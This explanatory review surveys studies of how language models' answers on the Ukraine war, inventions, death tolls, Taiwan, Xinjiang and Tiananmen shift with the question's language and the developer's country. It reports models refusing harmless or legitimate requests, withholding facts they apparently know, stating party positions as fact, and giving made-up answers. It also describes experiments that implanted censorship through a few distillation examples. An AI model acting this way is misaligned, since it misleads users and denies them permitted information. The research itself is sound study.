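The balance can range from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side only) to +100 (full agreement with the Russian side only). It was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned towards Ukraine overall, but how strongly they leaned changed with the language. The balance was lowest in Ukrainian, at −70.49, and highest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.31. Swedish scored −53.87, Russian −44.97 and Mandarin Chinese −42.72.

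Chupilkin then scored each country by averaging the balance of its official languages, and compared these scores with three measures of political attitudes. The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation between countries that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

| Compared with | Countries | r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 | 32% |
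| Failure to support six UN resolutions on the war, 2022–23 | 183 | 0.384 | 15% |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 | 50% |

The models' answers tended to lean less towards Ukraine in the official languages of countries with more favourable views of Russia, and more towards Ukraine in the languages of larger donors. All three models showed the same relationships, and removing any one pair of statements barely changed them. Many countries share a language and therefore a score, so the 183 countries are not independent tests. However, all three correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages.

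The results fit his proposal that wartime propaganda spreads into the languages of third countries, but some of the scores suggest simpler explanations. If Russian state media were the main influence, Russian should be among the languages that lean least towards Ukraine. However, its balance is only about three points from the average country's −47.92, and Mandarin leans less towards Ukraine than Russian does. Ukrainian is much further from the average. Among the other countries, Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland had the most pro-Ukrainian scores. People there, including journalists, have their own reasons to fear Russia, and a model could learn their view from ordinary writing that no government scripted.

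A model that understands a language poorly may give middling scores to every statement, which pulls the balance towards zero and makes the language look more sympathetic to Russia. This could affect Sango, which has very little text online. The Central African Republic, whose official languages are French and Sango, had the most Russia-leaning score of any country, at −38.25. Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported its armed forces. If the country's score is the average of its two official languages, French must have a balance of about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country, and the Russia-leaning result would come entirely from Sango.

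The model's weakness in some languages cannot explain all of these results. The correlations kept their direction when Chupilkin left out countries where English, French or Spanish is an official language, which removed many African countries with small local languages. The link with aid is also the strongest of the three, and most large donors are wealthy countries whose languages have plenty of text online.

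The study can show only a limited amount about facts because most of its statements concern motives, blame and fairness, which evidence cannot fully settle. The two statements in a pair are also not always opposites. Someone could consistently agree both that Russia's historical ties to Crimea give its claim some basis and that Ukraine's recognised borders support Ukraine's claim. Tests with names, numbers and dates come closer to measuring what a model treats as fact.

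### Who invented the radio

National disputes over who invented something are fairly mild, and it is easy to check whether an answer mentions a particular person. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models (five from China, five from the United States and one from Europe) about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. A judge model recorded whom each of the 75,896 answers named and whether the answer acknowledged any rival claimant.

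The models usually acknowledged the dispute. Only 4.6% of answers treated one person's claim as settled fact and named no rival. But the language of the question had a large effect on who appeared in the answer.

| Person | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
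| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Jost Bürgi | Logarithms | German | 98% | 88% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |

Across 49 people, asking in the language associated with a person multiplied the odds that the answer mentioned them by 1.80, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as answer length. For a person who would otherwise appear in half the answers, this raises the share to about 64%. The effect was larger for plain questions such as "Who invented the radio?" than for questions that named two candidates, since the model is likely to mention people named in the question in either language.

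A Soviet campaign promoted Popov as the inventor of radio, and Russia still celebrates Radio Day in his honour. To test whether official commemoration matters more generally, Guey and colleagues counted markers such as holidays, banknotes, statues and a place in school lessons. The language effect was somewhat stronger with each additional marker. But Choe and Bürgi had none of these markers and still appeared more often in Korean and German, so the effect can occur without a state campaign.

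Answers that treated one claim as settled fact were most common for insulin (23.6%), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%) and the aeroplane (10.0%), where a person famous in the English-speaking world has less famous foreign rivals. The figure for the radio was only 0.8%, so although asking in Russian made a mention of Popov more likely, the answers seldom presented him as the only inventor. On these subjects, the dominance of English-language history produced more one-sided answers than national campaigns in other languages did.

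### How many people an airstrike killed

Death tolls are a harder test, because a government that carried out an attack has reason to minimise them and the people it attacked have reason to exaggerate them. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, took airstrikes from a database of armed conflicts and repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes in Gaza, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes on alleged members of the Kurdish militant group PKK.

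The model's death estimates were 34% lower in the attacker's language, give or take 11 percentage points. If its average answer for a strike was 30 deaths in Arabic, that gap would mean about 20 in Hebrew. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe an attack by the other side instead. A simpler test of GPT-4 showed the same tendency.

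The researchers checked the model's estimates against Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found that they were too high in both languages. The higher figure was therefore not the true one, and the lower one was not necessarily government propaganda. The researchers think the model often failed to find the figure for the particular strike and gave the toll of a more famous attack, or the total for a whole conflict. Attacks with many deaths get more coverage in the language of the people attacked, so this mistake produces larger numbers in that language.

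The language gap therefore came partly from differences in news coverage and partly from the model's poor recall of individual events. The lower number was often closer to the news reports, even though it came from the attacker's language. A language gap alone cannot show which answer is more accurate, or whether either is accurate. Steinert and Kazenwadel also warn that they chose two conflicts where a gap was most likely to appear, because the sides speak clearly different languages.

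### Dates for childhood vaccines

The vaccine test by Waight and colleagues linked a country's share of a language's speakers to how often models gave that country's vaccination schedule. In some answers, the model also named the country's health ministry as its source without being asked for one. Vaccination schedules involve neither war nor national pride, so these results suggest that official text can shape answers in a language even when it is not propaganda.

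The American schedule was still the most common answer overall. Among all doses that both countries recommended, including those on which they agreed, Claude Opus gave the American age 64.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and GPT-4 77.8%.

### Other explanations for a language gap

These gaps may come from state media, or from people sincerely favouring their own country when they write in its language. The 37-country study gives some evidence that national pride isn't the whole explanation. Pride should make Swedish answers more favourable to Sweden as well as Vietnamese answers more favourable to Vietnam, but the extra favourability appeared mainly where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues' training experiment also suggests that state media plays a part, since government-scripted news changed a model's answers more than other Chinese text did. The two explanations are still hard to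 separate completely, because a government that controls the news also influences what its citizens sincerely believe.

For inventions and the war in Ukraine, ordinary national sentiment is a more plausible explanation than state campaigns. It could account for both Bürgi's advantage in German and Estonian writers' support for Ukraine. These studies show that models reproduce differences between languages, but provide little evidence of how much governments caused those differences.

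Translation could also create a gap by changing the meaning of a question, or the tone of an answer before a judge sees it. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both languages deals with much of the second problem. The questions that were not about China are a further check, because if answers in Chinese generally sounded more positive, the answers to those questions would have too. Guey and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people whose associated languages use the Latin alphabet, so that a judge model would not have to recognise a name in another script. The odds of a mention were still 1.49 times as high in the associated language. Death tolls are useful here because a number means the same in any language.

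Chupilkin's study is more exposed to translation errors. Software produced and checked all the translations, and nobody independently confirmed that the statements meant the same in all 112 languages. Removing one pair of statements at a time can reveal a problem with that pair, but not a language that the software translated badly throughout. Having native speakers check a sample of the translations would help, especially in the languages with the least text.

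A lack of training text is a third possible explanation. It cannot explain the Chinese results, since Chinese is one of the best-represented languages online. The airstrike results are also hard to explain this way, because the estimates were lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts, even though Turkish has many more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. The 37-country study includes small languages from countries with high press freedom, such as Icelandic and Estonian, and from countries with low press freedom, such as Turkmen and Tajik. However, speaker numbers are only a rough guide to how much text a model has seen, and a lack of text remains a serious problem for languages such as Sango.

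The amount of text about a person seems to explain only a small part of the language effect. In an analysis by Guey and colleagues, controlling for the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language reduced the effect only from 1.59 to 1.50. But Wikipedia articles are often translated, so their length may not reflect how much is written in school pages, forums and local news, where national differences are greatest.

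These studies control least for the possibility that a model infers who is asking. Someone who writes in Vietnamese probably lives in Vietnam, and the model may adjust its answer to that person's presumed interests, opinions or legal risks. Sometimes this is helpful, since a parent who asks about vaccines in Finnish probably wants the Finnish schedule. The more a language is confined to one country, the better it identifies the parent's health service. Either learning from official text or adapting to the presumed reader could therefore explain the vaccine result.

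Caution about local law could produce the link with press freedom. Simple flattery would not, because a model could flatter Swedes as easily as Vietnamese people. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Chinese censorship and American AI models, describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Testers in Australia made identical requests for political criticism about ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.

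This shows that some models apply a foreign country's speech rules to users outside that country. A question in Thai would give such a model even more reason to think that Thai law applied. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. The test measured refusals, which the newer language comparisons left out, so it shows only that this kind of caution might also soften the answers that models do give.

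A language gap can arise without the model adapting to the reader. In Waight and colleagues' training experiment, scripted news was enough to shift answers more in Chinese than in English. To find out how much adaptation contributes in commercial models, researchers could vary the language and the reader's stated location separately. They could ask a question in Turkish for a reader who says they live in Berlin, then in English for one who says they live in Ankara. If the answers followed the stated location, the model would be adapting to the reader, but if they followed the language, the training text would be the more likely cause. Guey and colleagues propose a related test, in which the language of the question changes but the model always answers in the same language. In their own study, 99.2% of answers were in the language of the question, so they could not tell whether the language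 affected what the model recalled or only how it wrote the answer.

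## Models built under Chinese content rules

Researchers look for a developer gap to learn what a model's developer contributes to its answers, which comparing one model's answers across languages cannot show. China is a natural place to start because its government has written rules about what chatbots may not produce and inspects chatbots before companies can launch them.

### What the law requires

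China's first rules specifically for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Article 4, as quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. These prohibitions make no exception for true statements, so even an accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 could break the rule.

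Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that in practice companies make two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service with the provincial CAC. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

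Colville, Yang and colleagues write in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, that a company's submission has to include its guidelines for labelling and vetting training data, the questions it used to test the model, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. CAC staff reportedly also run extensive tests of their own.

Technical standards later set numerical thresholds for applying these principles. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes a February 2024 standard and its successor, in effect since November 2025. A company must submit 2,000 test questions on several kinds of risk, including violations of core socialist values, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, and a refusal counts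 as acceptable. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions.

These thresholds reward caution. A company unsure which answer about Tibet would satisfy the regulator can train its model to refuse, and the refusal counts as a pass. The 5% limit should discourage this, but CEIAS thinks companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so they can avoid anything close to a sensitive topic.

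The sensitive topics cover a wide range. Colville and colleagues examined sample test questions that appear to come from a standards committee under the CAC. One sample, listed under separatism, is about how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, listed under subversion, is about how people display controversial art in public. The CAC's actual criteria are secret, so the samples are only a guide to them.

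From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. According to its public report, which Pan and Xu quote, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 became better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The rules can therefore affect both a model's training data and what a filter blocks.

By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services for March to April 2026* reports 72 more services and 49 more apps for those two months. In July 2026 China introduced further rules on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees them as part of a move from broad principles to detailed, practical requirements. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that providers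 must assess the safety of human-like chatbots before launch, and again at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

These documents all concern services for the public in China. A company could in principle give users abroad a less restricted model, so only tests can show whether the rules affect them too.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025 and the others from 2023. The 145 questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations, though they managed fewer with Ernie Bot.

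When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate among the American models was 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at about 8%, within the GPT models' range. But BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. If its 8% is a share of all its responses, about 21% of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

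The false answers followed three patterns. Some disputed the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, for example, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the central fact. An answer about internet censorship, for instance, described only lawful management to keep the internet clean. The rest were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

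For someone who knows little about the subject, a made-up answer is worse than a refusal because it gives no sign that anything is missing. Models can also refuse questions that users didn't intend to be political. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suggest this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Why training text is not enough

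Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese models asked in English did not respond much as American ones do, and GPT-4o did not start to refuse when asked in Chinese. This suggests that training text does not explain everything, because if it did, the language of a question should matter more than who built the model.

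Pan and Xu's choice of measure favours this result. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, because newspapers and web pages contain few examples of AI assistants refusing to answer. Ordinary text can easily make answers more favourable to a government, though, and Osmonbekov reports that American models' answers in Chinese lean towards Beijing. Pan and Xu's finding is therefore compatible with the evidence that state media affects models through their training data.

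The Chinese models might also have refused because they were weaker, or because their makers were serving customers with different tastes. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people in China can look up on the censored search engine Baidu. A weak model should struggle with these too, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, and the Chinese models refused far less often than on the full set.

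ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models that predates the Interim Measures, also had the lowest refusal rate. This is consistent with the law having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its low rate just as well, and a single model is weak evidence.

Pan and Xu think that companies restrict their models on purpose to comply with the government, but they don't claim to have proved it. They studied finished models and did not see companies decide what to restrict. All the Chinese companies work under the same government, so there is no unregulated one to compare them with. The measures also require lawful training data, so a company may have filtered even its English text. Comparing versions of one model from shortly before and after a rule change, with nothing else altered, would be better evidence.

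### Party positions stated as fact

A count of refusals misses answers that repeat the official line. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. Only 2.7% of R1's responses to them were refusals. The other 97.3% were stock answers that praised China or gave its official position. For example, the answer to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement presented as settled fact the state position that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. These figures don't show how often R1 gives such answers in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored.

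In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The ratio alone gives little indication of how common the problem is, since it could mean 4% against 1% or 40% against 10%.

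Later that year, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results as percentages. It compared the model's answers to each question with a list of party talking points and calculated the average share of points the answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in CAISI's DeepSeek report because CAISI had since added questions. On the new questions, an updated version of R1 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

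CAISI is part of the US government, which regards China as a rival. In announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That rivalry may affect what CAISI measures, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. A list of Chinese party talking points can reveal only one kind of slant. A low score for an American model shows that it does not repeat Beijing's positions, but not whether it repeats Washington's. CAISI's more recent evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, covered only capability and cost.

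CEIAS ran its own test in April 2026 and found the same difference between languages. It asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, first in English and then in Mandarin, and treated Taiwan separately. Claude rated how far each answer drifted from the country the question was about into Chinese official rhetoric. The table gives the share of answers with substantial drift on the ten most affected topics.

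| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Most of these questions had nothing to do with China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi first discussed Australia, then China's commitment to peace under the leadership of the Communist Party. Training text alone is unlikely to explain this, because few web pages about Australian foreign policy contain such a passage. It seems more likely that companies trained the models to use approved phrases on sensitive topics, and that the models then used them too widely. The topic made a large difference, but how friendly a country was towards China did not matter. The exact percentages are uncertain because CEIAS asked each question only once per language, used a service that passes requests to various hosts, and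 relied on an American model for the ratings.

The companies may do most of their compliance training in Chinese, which could explain the large gaps between English and Mandarin without any difference in training text. Results from other languages support this explanation. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Colville and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 vigorously defended China's actions in Xinjiang in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. If companies concentrate on Chinese and English, their compliance training will be less thorough in other languages.

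### A benchmark from Taiwan

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?", in English and in the traditional Chinese script that Taiwan uses. The test was hard to pass because a model had to answer all ten questions acceptably in both languages. All six Chinese models failed, and so did nine of the other eleven.

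The Chinese models scored an average of 2.5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1.7 in English, while the American and French models averaged 7.7 in Chinese and 8.3 in English. The two groups overlapped slightly. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English, higher than the French model Mistral Large 3, which scored 4 and 3.

Ju-Chun Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the benchmark measures agreement with Taiwan's side of the dispute. To pass, an answer must acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and avoid certain phrases, including "One China principle" and "inalienable part". Under the written rules, an answer that used these phrases would fail even if it attributed them to Beijing. Who governs Taiwan is a matter of record, but whether Taiwan is a country depends partly on which legal test one applies. A low score can therefore mean that a model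 repeated Chinese propaganda, refused to answer, or described both positions. The answers Ko describes from the two models that scored zero were either propaganda or refusals. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan a provincial-level region of the People's Republic, and its server returned an error for some questions.

Ko notes that three Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and suggests that their makers may have deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners. The evidence for this is weak. The largest difference was four questions, with DeepSeek Chat scoring 5 in Chinese and 1 in English. If the model had been equally likely to do better in either language on each of those four, it would have done better in the same language on all four one time in eight. Ko's test gives a smaller probability, just under 5%, but it relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few cases. CAISI and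 CEIAS both asked many more questions and found more of the party's positions in Chinese than in English. The script may explain part of the disagreement, since questions in traditional characters could lead a model to draw more on writing from Taiwan.

The paper also states that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but in its results only 12 scored differently in the two languages.

### Facts withheld and facts missing

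A model that gives a false answer about Tiananmen Square may never have learned what happened there, or it may have learned the facts and had them suppressed in post-training. Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish the two cases. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that learned the facts may occasionally state them, while one that never learned them should keep getting them wrong.

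In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and collected ten answers to each. The models often gave false answers but sometimes true ones. On Uyghur cultural traditions, for example, one model usually praised the government's protection of minorities but occasionally described the restrictions that people outside China have documented. A model is unlikely to produce such details by chance. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge and that their training suppresses it. When asked to judge whether their own answers were true, the models recognised the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

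The study shows that suppression happens, but not how often. The researchers started with 960 questions and kept those with the least accurate answers, preferring questions that produced a mix of truth and falsehood over those the models always refused. They took their list of true facts from one American model and checked it with another. This probably matters little for well-documented events, but the check would have missed any error that both models shared.

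Colville and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in DeepSeek, which usually answered sensitive questions with propaganda but in a few cases answered the same questions fully. An answer can also withhold a fact in the name of accuracy. When asked how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, DeepSeek gave no number, on the grounds of avoiding speculation and unverified details, and then praised the government's response as swift.

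Models may lack some facts altogether. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a completely inaccurate answer can come from sparse knowledge as well as censorship, and the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist could be an ordinary error by an early model. Their 100 conversations per question could help distinguish the two causes. If a model described Liu differently each time and never as a dissident, it probably had no information about him. Even a few correct answers would show that it had some. The paper reports averages, which don't show how the individual answers varied.

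### Whether the slant survives reuse

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and developers elsewhere build on them. According to Colville and colleagues, Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the adapted models created on the sharing platform Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. A developer can continue training the Chinese weights or use distillation to train a different model on a Chinese model's outputs, and the evidence for these two routes differs.

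With funding from the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign companies that had built on Chinese weights. They found no model entirely free of official Chinese guidance. The Japanese company Abeja had built its model on Qwen2.5 with a grant from Japan's economy ministry. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as Alibaba's product and said it was inclined to support China's official position. When a question used the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japan's control of them. When the researchers added the Chinese name, it said the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times.

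NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3. When researchers asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. Further training had apparently hidden V3's original behaviour without removing it. The study can't establish how often users would encounter that behaviour, because it is qualitative and the researchers repeated a question only when they doubted the first answer.

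*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a distillation experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds custom models for finance and other regulated industries. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as the student. The teacher answered a question about detention camps for Uyghurs by claiming there was no evidence of them. The student answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

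CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave more details in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted on a programmers' forum under the name cgorlla. The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing helps separate reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two subjects differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the American model it started from.

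This is a careful measurement of a rather favourable case. The training examples were all finance problems, and none touched on a subject that is sensitive in China, so the student never saw the teacher censor anything. The remaining danger was that the teacher's traits might pass through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers written by a model that already preferred them. But according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, this happens only when teacher and student share a base model, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not. Gorlla acknowledges that the theory predicted CTGT's result, and Albergotti notes that it comes from a single pair of models. The result does support the practical conclusion that a bank can distil DeepSeek's financial reasoning into an American model without acquiring its views on Xinjiang.

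*R1dacted*, an earlier paper by Naseh and colleagues, shows how much the training examples matter. DeepSeek itself had distilled R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Casademunt and colleagues likewise found that the largest Llama version produced falsehoods much less often than R1. Ko cites *R1dacted* as evidence that censorship carries over to R1's distilled models, but the paper found almost none in the six that DeepSeek made.

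Naseh and colleagues then tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary distillation examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model gave censored answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The rate was still 82% with only ten stock answers, and 98.5% with ten flat refusals instead. The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship. It also spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects.

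So a few dozen answers among a thousand can be enough, at least when the student is a Chinese model. CTGT's experiment differed in both its student, which was American, and its examples, which avoided China. Gorlla plans to try a Chinese student next. Keeping the American student but including some of DeepSeek's answers about China would be just as useful, because a company distilling a general-purpose assistant rather than a financial one would probably collect some of those answers unintentionally.

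## Whether models from elsewhere follow their own governments

Russian, American and Korean models should lean towards their own governments' positions if the jurisdiction hypothesis holds outside China. Researchers have tested models from few countries other than China and the United States, and many of their results do not fit this pattern.

### Russian chatbots

Russia is the closest match to the Chinese case. In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Russian president's human rights council, complained that two Russian assistants, Yandex's Alice and VKontakte's Marusia, would not answer certain questions about Ukraine. These included questions about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk and the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha. He said ChatGPT at least gave both sides. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chatbots Slammed for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), Yandex's head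 of AI development hinted that an answer the Kremlin considered wrong could lead to criminal prosecution. Developers rarely link their models' refusals to the law so openly.

A larger test found the same caution. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested how 14 models described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals, but YandexGPT and GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, refused much more often in Russian. They also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Many of these refusals had identical wording, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's answer. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page.

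A company can be most cautious about its own country's politicians without pressure from its government. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, although no American law forbids chatbots from describing American politicians. Many of the other models, including one from the Chinese company Baidu, showed no such clear pattern.

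By January 2026 Alice was answering questions about the war, at least in Russian. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, used EU funding to test Alice and five other chatbots. The others were Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (Euronews, 2026). He asked each one seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, all based on Russian propaganda narratives, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Two people scored the 126 answers. According to the Lithuanian outlet Res Publica, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's narrative in six of its seven Russian answers, including the false claim that the massacre was staged. In English it refused to answer six of the seven questions.

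Pro-Kremlin text in the training data could explain the Russian answers, but it does not easily explain why the same assistant refused to answer in English. A rule that Yandex added later is a more likely explanation. The test was small, with one answer per question in each language. It also covered only Russian narratives, so it could not detect a chatbot that repeated Ukrainian state positions too readily.

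Russia Matters found one possible example of a chatbot taking a Ukrainian position when it put the same nine questions to five chatbots from five countries on 21 July 2026. Asked what year the Russia–Ukraine war began, Claude, France's Mistral and Alice all gave 24 February 2022. Only the Ukrainian chatbot, Lapathoniia, answered 2014, which is Ukraine's official position. Either date is defensible, because the answer depends on whether the earlier fighting in Crimea and eastern Ukraine counts as part of the same war. This is only one answer, but it shows why researchers should test models from both sides of a dispute.

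### How models from four regions describe politicians

The broadest comparison of models by region is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026). The researchers asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and the Gulf about 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six UN languages each model supported.

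The researchers first asked a model about a person without mentioning opinions, for example "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Asking a model directly for its political views is less like ordinary use, and the replies change a lot with the wording of the question.

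The researchers also tagged each person with the causes they were associated with, such as equality or nationalisation, and calculated each model's average score for each of the 61 tags. To compare regions, they took each region's score for a tag and subtracted the tag's average across all regions, then the region's own average across all tags. The results therefore show which kinds of people a region's models describe more favourably than other models do, but not whether the descriptions are accurate.

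Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups. They were relatively critical of people associated with nationalisation and Marxism, while Russian models were relatively positive about them. Another comparison was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the developer differ in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects.

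These differences are better evidence of a shared outlook than of obedience to a state. Most of the tags describe values, and governments seldom have an official position on whether a particular environmentalist deserves praise. Models from companies under the same government also differed. Google's Gemini was much more favourable to people associated with progressive causes than xAI's Grok was. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, which was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe. Even the Russian models were relatively positive about both supporters and opponents of the United States, which would be strange if they reflected the Kremlin's positions.

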